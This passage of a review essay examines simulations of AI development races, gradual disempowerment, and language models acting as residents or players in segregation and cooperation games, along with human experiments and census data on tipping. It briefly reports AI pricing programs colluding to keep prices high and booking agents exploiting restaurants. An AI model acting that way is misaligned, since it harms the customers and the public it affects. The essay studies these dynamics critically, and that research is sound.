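*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who imitate successful competitors instead of strategizing perfectly. Teams from a population of 100 race in pairs over W rounds. A safe team bears a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids this cost and moves at speed s, but with probability p_r a disaster wipes out its winnings. Each round also brings a small market benefit b, which an unsafe team loses if it is found out, with probability p_fo. The first team to finish wins a large prize B.

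From time to time, a team A compares its earnings f_A with another team B's earnings f_B, and adopts B's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))). With β = 0.1, a team has a 73% chance of copying one that earns 10 more. Teams also occasionally try a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculated how often each strategy prevails in the long run.

If the race is short, the prize outweighs everything earned along the way. With B = 10,000, W = 100, s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, the average payoffs per round are roughly these:

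| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 60 | 30 |

Each team earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but two unsafe teams earn less than two safe ones. In general, developers are collectively better off safe when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours safety only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. In this zone, unsafe development spreads even though every team would prefer that all of them were safe.

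In the upper part of the zone, by contrast, the starting mixture of safe and unsafe teams can decide the result for a long time, as in Schelling's tipping model. At p_r = 0.7, an unsafe team earns only 45 against a safe one, so it does worse than the safe teams around it as long as about four-fifths of the population is safe. Below that share, unsafe development takes over. Even from a mostly safe start, the population would eventually spend most of its time unsafe.

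With five teams in each race, the upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94 because one unsafe team is enough to win the prize. The lower limit stays at 0.33.

Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps only in the dilemma zone. When the risk of disaster is above that zone, teams are already safe, and when it is below, forcing them to be safe reduces their payoffs more than the disasters would. In long races, where the prize is remote and teams depend on what they earn each round, teams can even be too cautious. For example, if the benefit per round is b = 4, the cost of safety is c = 1, the probability of disaster is p_r = 0.2 and the probability that unsafe development is exposed is p_fo = 0.5, two unsafe teams would each earn 1.2 a round and two safe teams only 1. Safe development still takes over, because the risk of exposure puts a lone unsafe team at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues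 recommend encouraging risk-taking in such cases.

This advice depends on defining welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the main model, only the unsafe team loses its winnings in a disaster. In an extension, the rival in the same race loses its winnings too, and the short-race limits do not change. Neither version includes harm to the public, so recklessness that benefits developers in a low-risk zone may not benefit everyone else.

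The short-race limits did stay the same when teams could also play a conditional strategy, which is safe at first and then copies the rival's previous move, and changing β a hundredfold left the pattern intact. The model therefore passes a small substitution test, but the test covers only a narrow class of agents, since every team copies whoever earns more. It would not cover a developer that stayed safe regardless of its rivals' earnings.

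*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) ran the same race as an agent-based simulation and changed who competes with whom. Results hardly changed when each developer competed only with its four or eight neighbours on a square grid, rather than in a population where everyone could meet everyone. But on scale-free networks, where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe development fell in almost the whole range of speeds and risks. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole population through a small minority of its members. Payoffs and behaviour were the same on the grid and the networks, so the difference in results comes from who competes with whom. The paper's only evidence that AI developers form such a network is general evidence that innovation networks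 are very uneven.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that punishing all risk-taking can lower welfare in a short race. Letting developers choose whether to sign binding safety agreements, and punishing only those who break them, improved outcomes in every short-race scenario the paper considers. Researchers have since run similar races with human players, and *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play users, developers and regulators.

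### When everyone shares the disaster

A catastrophe that harms winners and losers alike might seem a strong reason for caution. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work) it may be no deterrent at all. Two players decide whether to deploy a system worth V, at a cost I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a loss D to each of them. If the second player's share of the prize is S, the payoffs are

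first player: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels in the comparison. The player prefers to go first whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D.

For example, take π = 0.8, D = 100, I = 10, V = 20 and S = 0. Going first yields 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and going second yields −20. Both players therefore rush to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −194 and −200, and going first is still better. A player with no rival would deploy only if V were above 37.5 when D is 100, or above 262.5 when D is 1,000. Players in a race deploy once V is above 12.5 in both cases. Tan calls the range of V between the racing threshold and the no-rival threshold the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible catastrophe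 gets worse.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys with the same chance of failure. If waiting made the rival wait too, the payoff from waiting would be 0 instead of −20, and the size of D would matter again. Tan defends the assumption for a race that is already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Much of the difference between the results depends on whether one side's restraint can still influence the other's.

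Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. A regulator could require the first player to post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. A private penalty of 2D (200 in the first example) raises the threshold to 62.5, the level that is best for the two players together. Tan admits that no one could post collateral worth twice the damage from a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty still raises the threshold. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the second player 40% of it has the same effect as the full penalty.

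The players' identities matter through their beliefs. If each thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, going first seems to prevent some of the danger, and the threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. This motive grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so the players who worry most about disaster may race hardest. Tan's proposal to verify how close each side is to deployment has a related weakness. Verification reduces the pressure to race while both sides are far from deployment, but a laggard who learns that its rival is nearly ready has a reason to rush. Armstrong and colleagues' result about public information is consistent with this.

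### Models of gradual disempowerment

None of these simulated races includes the network of automated firms in Critch's Production Web scenario. A limited literature search found no agent-based model of gradual disempowerment, although some related simulations exist.

Sahoo's (2026) *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* is the closest in subject. He assumes that institutions attend to vivid crises at the expense of slow problems, lose the experts who could have foreseen those problems, and increasingly hand decisions to AI systems whose values are out of date. He reports that people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. His simulation uses coupled equations for whole institutions, so it has no individual agents whose decision rules a researcher could replace. The three mechanisms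 also reinforce one another, which is the one-sidedness that Jedlička criticised. Jedlička notes a similar limit in Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of AI systems that improve themselves without end, in which the only outside disruption is limited resources.

Other simulations do have agents but address different questions. *When artificial agents begin to outperform us* models cooperators, defectors, free riders and "super-reciprocators", and finds that strong consensus forms at low population densities. It measures properties such as coherence and environmental stress among artificial agents, rather than people's control over firms and governments. CrashLab, built by the think tank New Consensus, simulates a million households, 50,000 firms, three banks and a government. Firms replace workers with AI, households spend less, and firms respond by cutting more workers. This is one of the economic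 feedbacks that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, but it concerns jobs and demand, and a society can suffer a slump without losing control of its institutions.

A model of disempowerment would also have to record which people lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. A simulation that reported only humans' total share of income or influence could not distinguish a broad loss of control from a takeover by a small group of owners.

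### When competition favours cooperation

Competition can also favour cooperative behaviour, as it does in the long race modelled by Han and colleagues. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, and no chance that unsafe teams are exposed, teams that are always safe can withstand competition from unsafe ones only if the risk of disaster is above 64%. For teams that play the conditional strategy, the threshold is only 25%. An unsafe team can exploit a conditional one for just one round, because both are unsafe after that, while conditional teams that meet each other stay safe throughout. In a short race the conditional strategy has no advantage over always being safe, because the rival wins the prize before anyone can respond.

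Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, give a more general reason why exploitation may not benefit the exploiter. The harder a system exploits patterns in others' behaviour, the more reason those others have to change their behaviour, so the gains shrink. They imagine restaurant-booking programs that reserve tables they will not use, until restaurants overbook in response and hundreds of people cannot get dinner. They define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones, and they say competition between individuals can be part of it.

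Trivedi and colleagues' argument does not establish that competition will reward cooperative systems. In the booking example, everyone adapts and ends up worse off. The researchers warn that a society can get stuck in a bad arrangement, and that AI systems can change in days while laws and customs take months or years. Retaliation protects people only if they notice the exploitation and can respond before the damage is done.

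*Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who must pay to monitor an AI system, and treats trust as a decision to monitor it less. Users and companies adapt to each other, and companies can shift growing risks onto users unless checking a new system stays cheap. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers or watch the regulators, and compares how well each role encourages safe development. Such scrutiny is one way to impose the penalty that reverses the drift in the selection equation.

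The size of the prize matters as much as scrutiny. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this line of modelling, notes that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all arms race. It argues that development need not work this way if developers share safety benchmarks, test one another's systems or agree to spread extraordinary profits more widely, which would raise the second player's share in Tan's model. The race results above therefore show what follows if AI development is a winner-takes-all contest, but they are weak evidence that it is one.

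Even where these conditions hold, cooperation between some parties can harm others. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs cooperated with each other by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. Competition among AI firms could likewise favour systems that deal reliably with other firms' systems, whether or not they treat people well. A model that measured only whether firms kept their agreements would count such systems as a success even if they treated people badly.

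## Language models as residents and players

In the simulations described so far, researchers wrote either the agents' decision rules or the procedure by which agents learned them. In a generative agent-based model, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, like those behind chatbots) makes some or all of the decisions. The researcher describes an agent's situation in words, and the program's reply becomes the agent's move. This matters particularly for Critch's claim, because such programs could end up running firms like those in his story. But the decision rule now depends on both the language model and the wording of the description, so it is harder to tell what the researcher has replaced.

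### Five language models on the checkerboard

*Observing Micromotives and Macrobehavior of Large Language Models* (Cheng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models as residents of Schelling's checkerboard: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. The board had 400 squares and 180 residents from each of two groups. Depending on the version, the groups were young and old people, men and women, white and black people, or theists and atheists.

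Each prompt gave a resident's group and the number of surrounding squares, out of eight, that held members of the same group. Instead of asking for a decision, Cheng and colleagues asked for two ratings from 0 to 10, one for moving and one for staying. They repeated the question ten times for each number of like neighbours and averaged the ratings. If the average is y for moving and n for staying, the resident's probability of moving is

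e^y / (e^y + e^n).

For example, ratings of 6 and 4 give 88%, and equal ratings give 50%. The simulation then needs only a short table of probabilities, one for each combination of group and number of like neighbours.

At the start, about 51% of neighbouring pairs belonged to the same group. The board became substantially segregated with all five language models. Cheng and colleagues scored the change, with lower numbers meaning more segregation. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.277 for Gemini 1.5 to 0.294 for Qwen2-72B.

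Segregation scores hardly depended on how biased a language model appeared in ordinary tests. On LangBiTe, a benchmark in which a higher percentage means less bias, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 34% for age and GPT-4o scored 91%, but their average segregation scores were 0.289 and 0.292. Cheng and colleagues also tested two smaller models, MAP-Neo and MiniCPM, each in an ordinary version and one whose training they expected to reduce bias. The less biased versions had slightly higher segregation scores on average (0.305 compared with 0.268 for MiniCPM), but their boards still segregated. They concluded that removing bias from language models may not prevent segregation if many people follow the models' advice. This is close to Critch's view that aligning individual systems may not be enough.

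### Preferences written into the prompt

The prompt also contained rules for the ratings. One rule made satisfaction depend only on which groups the neighbours belonged to. Another made satisfaction higher when many neighbours belonged to the resident's own group and lower when many belonged to the other. Cheng and colleagues added these rules because, without them, the language models gave reasons that went beyond the neighbours' demographics, which does not fit Schelling's assumptions.

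The second rule states Schelling's assumption in plain English. In the simulations without language models, a board usually segregated if residents preferred a larger share of their own group and followed that preference much more often than chance. The prompt made all five language models behave this way. They could still differ in how steeply their ratings changed with the number of like neighbours, but a three-point gap in ratings is enough to make a move 95% likely. The segregation therefore followed largely from the prompt.

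Cheng and colleagues also tried two simpler prompts, neither of which stated a preference. One gave the resident's group and the number of like neighbours, then asked for a yes or no. The other added what the neighbourhood would look like after a move. With white and black residents, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.284 with the rules, and 0.986 and 0.998 with the simpler prompts. Two versions of MiniCPM gave similar results. Changing the prompt moved the score by about 0.7, while switching among the five main language models moved the average by less than 0.02.

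Cheng and colleagues described the answers to the simpler prompts as random and treated them as a failure of prompting. That may be right, since they also found the yes and no answers inconsistent. But residents with no preference between groups would leave the board just as mixed as residents who answer at random, so the test cannot distinguish a language model that misunderstands the question from one that has no preference for its own group.

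The same difficulty affects their analysis of the explanations that came with the ratings. They counted explanations based on having many or few similar neighbours as signs of bias, and by this measure GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most biased. But according to the prompt, satisfaction depends on the number of similar neighbours, so a language model that followed the instructions well would look the same as a prejudiced one.

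Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every prompt about race and suggested judging a neighbourhood by its safety, amenities and quality of life. Cheng and colleagues left the model out of the race simulations, so their finding on race covers four of the five language models. In a substitution test, though, a refusal still counts as a decision rule. If residents who get no rating stay put, a city of them remains as mixed as it started.

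Their most widely applicable claim is that segregation depends on how many people follow AI advice. They let GPT-4o guide some residents while the rest decided at random. The board was highly segregated when everyone followed GPT-4o, and about as mixed as at the start when roughly 60% decided at random. They call 40% use of language models a tipping point, but say elsewhere that the result does not imply a specific threshold for real interactions between people and AI.

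The comparison depends on the assumption that people without AI advice move at random. If the independent residents had even mild preferences for their own group, as Schelling's do, the board might segregate when nobody used AI. The curve mainly measures how much random movement it takes to break up clusters. Van de Rijt and colleagues had made a similar observation about residents whose choices are mostly noise.

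The narrower remaining result is that five quite different language models can follow a stated preference consistently enough to segregate a board, even when their ratings are irregular, as GPT-3.5-turbo's were. This gives little evidence about what they would advise someone who asked, in their own words, where to live.

### One resident who delegates the counting

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, made a much smaller substitution, using a language model for one step of one resident's program while the others followed the usual program. Their board had 400 squares and about 320 residents. Each neighbour sent this resident a sentence, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", depending on the neighbour's group. The language model was prompted to have a passion for either blue or red, and it sorted the neighbours into similar and different.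 The usual program then checked whether the resident was content and, if not, moved it to a random empty square.

Before running the simulation, Blando and colleagues checked whether four versions of the language model Qwen3.5 could do the sorting. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), often chose the wrong category or got stuck. The version with 2 billion parameters handled simple messages but got stuck on a list of three neighbours. The versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters passed every check.

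In the full simulation, the share of contented residents rose from about 65% to nearly 100% within 60 steps, with or without the language model. Statistical tests on 20 runs of each version found no significant difference. The ordinary runs took about two seconds in total, and those with the language model took about two and a half hours.

This result was almost certain in advance. A resident whose language model sorts its neighbours correctly follows the same decision rule as everyone else. Even if the model sorted them badly, one resident out of 320 would directly change the share of contented residents by only about 0.3 percentage points, while the confidence intervals could be up to ten points wide. The study is more useful for verification, which means checking that a program matches the model's description. It also shows that anyone making a claim about "language models" in general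 would have to include the small versions that failed, or explain why they do not count.

### Six language models and a housing dilemma

A model with real choices gives a different answer. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 residents in nine blocks with room for 50 people each. There were no groups, so the model cannot measure segregation. Satisfaction depended only on ρ, the share of a block's places that were taken:

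satisfaction = 2ρ if ρ is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − ρ if ρ is above 0.5.

The best arrangement has 25 people in every block. Everyone then has a satisfaction of 1, for a total of 225.

Residents who care only about themselves may not reach this arrangement because they prefer a crowded block to an equally underfilled one. Suppose one block has 20 people, each with a satisfaction of 0.8, and another has 30, each with a satisfaction of 0.9. Someone who moves from the first to the second raises their own satisfaction from 0.8 to 0.88, but the total for the two blocks falls from 43 to 41.72 because the first becomes emptier and the second more crowded.

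The prompt gave each resident the formula for its own satisfaction, the total satisfaction of all residents, and other residents' recent moves. It told residents to consider both the personal and collective results, but not how to weigh them. In some runs, residents could also post anonymous messages on a shared board and like each other's messages. After each step, the program deleted the half of the messages with the fewest likes. Li and colleagues measured total satisfaction once at least 90% of residents had not moved for three steps.

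| Language model | Share of best possible total, no message board | With message board |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 85.6% | 93.4% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 100% | 100% |

A total of 85.7% results when two blocks are empty and the 225 residents are spread evenly over the other seven. Most residents then have a satisfaction of 0.86. The first person to move to an empty block would have only 0.04, so nobody moves, although 22 people who moved there together would all be slightly better off.

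The residents' recorded reasoning shows how the two kinds of city came about. In one run, an o1-mini resident moved for a personal gain of 0.02, although this reduced the total by 1.44. A DeepSeek-R1 resident gave up 0.02 to raise the total by 1.40.

With a tolerance of ten percentage points, total satisfaction fails the substitution test over these six language models. It also matters that Li and colleagues' prompt left the models to decide how to balance self-interest against the common good. The results were nearly the same in Cheng and colleagues' study, where the prompt fixed the preference.

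The message board was a change of structure, but its effect depended on which language model played the residents. It raised the total by about eight points with o1-mini, whose most popular message urged everyone to stay where they were to keep densities balanced, and made almost no difference with o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the total by 14 points. In this simulation, changing the participants did more than this change of structure, the reverse of what Critch's practical advice would suggest.

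Li and colleagues call o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B "Adaptive Egoists" and the other three models "Altruistic Optimizers", and regard these as intrinsic tendencies that do not depend on the wording of the prompt. The results support this for the three models that always reached 100%, but less well for o1-mini. When the prompt also asked residents to consider how their moves would affect other people's decisions, and to plan for the long term, o1-mini's total rose from 85.6% to 93.6% without any message board. That increase is as large as the effect of the board. Li and colleagues also report only one figure per condition, without the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a small difference is chance.

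### Changing labels and changing layout

An undated, anonymous manuscript, *Social Context Matters*, tests whether the outcome depends on what the two groups represent. In its simulation, the language model Qwen2.5-coder:32B makes the decisions for 50 residents on a board of 225 squares. At the end, 93% of neighbouring pairs belonged to the same group when the groups were liberals and conservatives, 82% when they were white and black families, 68% when they were red and blue teams, and 54% when they were people with high and low incomes.

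These figures are weak evidence. The manuscript reports that an average of 61.6 residents had no neighbour from the other group in the political version, but the simulation has only 50 residents. Its table also lists a single run for four of the five pairs of groups, though the text mentions at least ten runs. The political prompt mentions shared values and comfort with neighbours who hold different views, while the income prompt mentions property values and local amenities. These hints, rather than the group labels, could explain the difference between the results.

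In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a much cleaner test of wording. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player receives 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player nothing. Each game lasted ten rounds, and they ran each version 30 times.

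Every player had the same persona, a strategic agent who wants to maximise its payoff. Only the layout of the description varied, between a paragraph of prose, a list of bullet points and a table of labels and values. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted persona than with the prose one.

The layout of the persona mattered even when the best move was obvious. Against a program that always cooperates, a player earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so always defecting maximises its payoff. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the tabular persona than with the prose one. That is the largest gap possible, so it defected in practically every round with the table and practically never with the prose. With the bulleted persona it earned 1.46 points less per round than with the table, so it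 defected about a quarter of the time.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with other language models. The gap in cooperation was about 77 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have suggested that layout does not matter.

Describing the game in moral terms made GPT-5.2 more cooperative than a standard or risk-based description did. Presenting the history of earlier rounds differently had a small effect, usually changing cooperation by less than ten points.

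### An echo chamber with fixed opinions

Ye and colleagues' other case is less like a game. It simulated a social network of 100 users, all run by GPT-5.2. Each user had a short biography and one of five opinions on regulating advanced AI, from strongly against to strongly in favour. Over 15 rounds, users could post, repost, reply or do nothing, and saw only posts from connected accounts. Opinions never changed, so the simulation can show whether users interact mainly with those who agree with them, but not whether they become more extreme.

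The main measure was the share of interactions between users with similar opinions, weighted by how often they interacted. This share was 46% when the initial network had few connections between like-minded users and 54% when it had slightly more. It was 76% when supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions and 69% when opponents did. Showing users ten recommended posts instead of five raised the share from 54% to 57%. Changing how often users were active or how much they remembered had no significant effect.

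These results should be treated as different in kind from the 76-point gap. Who connects to whom is part of the structure, so one would expect it to affect an echo chamber, as Ye and colleagues point out. A persona's layout, by contrast, has no counterpart in the social situation being simulated. The claim that users mostly interact with like-minded people holds for every choice of well-connected users that Ye and colleagues tried, but not for the network with the fewest like-minded connections, so it needs a condition about the network.

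### The proposed audit

Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should draw only conclusions that have passed checks like these. They offer a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). One part covers the design, including the choice of language model, the agents' memory, who interacts with whom, and the size of the population. The other covers ways of presenting the same design to the language model, such as using prose or bullet points, changing the order of instructions, or identifying agents by letters or first names.

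An accompanying "audit card" sets out the procedure. Researchers state their claim and decide which changes to the simulation are relevant to it. Before testing, they write down which changes they will make and what results would show that the claim still holds. Afterwards, they report how sensitive the result was to those changes and limit the claim accordingly. The card classifies a claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. Simulations that only suggest hypotheses need modest checks, those that explain why something happens need more, and those that inform policy need the most.

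One objection is that every method is sensitive to something. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have developed procedures for this, such as sensitivity analysis in statistics. A more practical objection is that testing every combination of choices takes too many runs. Four language models, three layouts and three descriptions of a game make 36 combinations, and running each 30 times takes 1,080 runs. Ye and colleagues answer that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim.

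It may be hard to know in advance which choices those are. In their experiments, changing the layout of the persona reversed the outcome, while changing the layout of the game's history did little. They explain that a persona shapes an agent's strategy, whereas the history shapes only what it recalls. This is plausible, but they could be confident in it only after running both tests. They sensibly recommend that researchers publish a list of what they did not test, which would at least let others fill the gaps.

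### Substitution when the rule includes its wording

For the substitution test, the name of a language model is an incomplete description of a decision rule. The rule consists of the language model m, including its version and settings, together with the wording w of its prompts. A researcher should therefore measure two distances:

d( P(Y | S, m, w), P(Y | S, m′, w) ), which compares language models that receive the same wording, and

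d( P(Y | S, m, w), P(Y | S, m, w′) ), which compares two wordings with the same language model.

If w and w′ mean the same to a human reader, the distance between wordings shows how much the result depends on the researcher's phrasing. A gap between language models that is no larger than this distance may not reflect any difference between the models. Two researchers who used GPT-5.2 for Ye and colleagues' game, one with a prose persona and the other with bullet points, would get measures of its cooperativeness that differ by 76 points.

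Similar results across language models do not prove that a process is agent-agnostic either, because the prompt's wording may have imposed the result. Cheng and colleagues' simulation illustrates this. One check is to remove the sentence that states the preference, and then to reverse the preference. If the board segregates only when the prompt asks for like neighbours, the result depends on an instruction that all the residents share. Another check is to replace the language model with a short formula that follows the same instruction. If the outcome stays the same, the language model is not needed to produce it.

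Almost all these simulations also use copies of one language model within each run. The exceptions are Blando and colleagues' single resident and Cheng and colleagues' mixture of GPT-4o with random movers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their residents lack the variety of a human population. Replacing o3-mini residents with Gemini residents in increasing proportions, as the substitution test calls for, would show whether a few Gemini residents could lead the city out of its arrangement with two empty blocks. Cheng and colleagues suggest mixing language models in future work.

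Sensitivity to wording means different things depending on what the language models represent. When they stand in for people, as in Ye and colleagues' argument, a large effect of bullet points is an error, because nothing about the people being modelled corresponds to a prompt's layout. When the question is how AI systems would behave in a market, the language models are the participants, and the companies that use them will write instructions in many ways. The 76-point gap is then a fact about the agents, and the class C must include every layout that companies might plausibly use. An outcome that held across all these layouts would be much better evidence for Critch's claim than one that held across five language models with a single prompt.

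None of the simulations in this section can test the part of his claim that relies on selection, because badly performing residents and players stay in the simulation and nobody copies the more successful ones. If the population in Ye and colleagues' game could switch between personas, it might abandon the prose version, which earns less against opponents who always cooperate. It might also keep that version, because two prose players who cooperate earn 3 points a round, while two players who defect earn 1. The outcome would depend on which players meet, as it did for the conditional strategies in Han and colleagues' race.

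## Evidence from people, cities and markets

Researchers wrote, trained or prompted every decision rule in the simulations so far, so an outcome that holds under all of those rules may still not hold for people. Gode and Sunder checked this by comparing business students with programs that bid at random, and other researchers have run segregation games and AI races with human players. Researchers can set the rules of interaction in these laboratory experiments, whereas records of real cities and markets give them almost no control but show how people behave outside the laboratory.

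### Schelling's game with human players

Experimenters cannot easily make volunteers prefer neighbours from one group, so experiments on segregation assign each player a type and reward players according to who ends up near them. In *Sequential versus simultaneous schelling models*, Benito, Branas-Garza and colleagues (2011) had people play Schelling's spatial model, choosing either one after another or all at once. The players ended up segregated in both versions.

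Benito-Ostolaza, Branas-Garza and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic behaviour in Schelling dynamics*, also found full segregation in most cases. They then made moving costly and extended the theory to players who think ahead. Suppose a player earns 10 from having a neighbour of her own type, and moving costs 4. If she expects the person beside her to leave and someone of her type to arrive, she earns 10 by waiting and only 6 by moving. With such players, the game has only one equilibrium in which nobody could do better by changing plans at any stage, and that equilibrium is far from full segregation. In their experiments, fully segregated groups became much rarer as the cost of moving rose. The degree of segregation also depended on how many players thought ahead.

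The theorems about Schelling's model don't cover residents who predict what others will do. Adding such residents is realistic and can change the outcome when moving is expensive.

The experiments are weaker evidence about real neighbourhoods. Experimenters set the players' preferences by rewarding them for having similar neighbours, much as Cheng and colleagues set their language models' preferences in the prompt. The early experiments were also small and arranged people in one dimension, which makes segregation especially likely. Residents on Pancs and Vriend's ring separated completely even when they wanted an equal mix.

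### An AI race between human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built an online game based on the kind of race that Han and colleagues had modelled. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company that competed with the other's to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, knowing the other's earlier choices.

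Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe companies also earned more in each round. Two safe companies earned 1 each, and two unsafe companies earned 2 each. If only one company was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and its safe rival earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had moved further won 100, and companies that tied split the prize. A winner or joint winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, which was the only difference between the three groups.

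The rules imply these average earnings in a race of nine rounds, the expected length:

| How the two companies behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both always unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| One always unsafe, the other always safe | 109 and 5 | 49 and 5 | 12 and 5 |
| One unsafe in a single round, the other always safe | 109 and 9 | 103 and 9 | 99 and 9 |

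A single unsafe round wins the whole prize against a rival who always plays safe, and it adds at most a 10% risk of a setback. A high maximum risk therefore penalizes constant unsafe play but does little to discourage the first unsafe round. A rival who responds with unsafe play is a stronger deterrent.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the data did not support them. Participants chose unsafe development about as often under a maximum risk of 90% as under 60%. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers had measured by letting them choose among six gambles, did not predict their choices either. After the first wave of data, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. These participants chose unsafe development more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption in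 the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the discussion agree on this one.)

The result on risk attitudes is a small substitution test that favours Critch. Cautious and bold people who faced the same race behaved much alike. The odds of an unsafe choice were an estimated 20% or so lower for people who had picked the riskiest gamble than for those who had picked the safest. The uncertainty around this figure allows for at most a small effect in the expected direction, with bolder people making more unsafe choices. But a single choice among gambles is a crude measure of character, and people may differ in other ways that matter more in a race.

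The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. They examined 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. The odds that a participant chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In their planned regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect of the rival's last move was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

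The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both companies had just been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this estimate was barely significant, and only when the analysis included first-round choices. When a company had just been unsafe, a larger lead slightly increased its estimated odds of being unsafe again.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices. Some people may have made them for the higher earnings per round. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, and also that setbacks harmed only the company that had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished, and 44% of those they analysed were South African.

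They also fitted an evolutionary model in which players copy more successful strategies. Players could always be safe, always be unsafe, or start with either and then copy the rival's last move. Earlier race models had often omitted the strategy that starts unsafe and then copies. When imitation is strong, the model predicts that always being unsafe wins at a maximum risk of 10%, starting unsafe and then copying wins at 60%, and starting safe and then copying wins at 90%. People showed no such difference between 60% and 90%. The model matched their behavior best when imitation was so weak that a player would adopt a strategy earning 10 more only 52% of the time, compared with 73% in Han and colleagues' earlier model. This fit depends more on noise than on selection, so it gives little support to the idea that competition eliminated careful players.

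### Tipping in American neighbourhoods

Surveys suggest that white Americans prefer neighbourhoods with about 10% minority residents and strongly avoid those with more than 25%. One source for this, cited in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (Card, Mas and Rothstein, 2008), is a 1991 article in which William Clark tested Schelling's model against surveyed preferences. What people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do, so Card and colleagues looked for tipping in census records from 1970 to 2000.

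In their theory, white and minority households bid for the same homes, and white bids fall as the minority share rises. If minority demand grows slowly, a neighbourhood can stay mixed for a long time while its minority share gradually rises. Beyond some share, called the tipping point, the two groups' bids no longer balance at any mixture, and white households leave until none remain.

Card and colleagues divided over a hundred metropolitan areas into census tracts of about 4,000 people. For each decade, they compared a tract's initial minority share (everyone except non-Hispanic whites) with the change in its white population, as a percentage of its initial total population. They located a city's tipping point by finding the minority share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate. Tracts below it usually gained white residents faster than average, and tracts above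 it more slowly or not at all.

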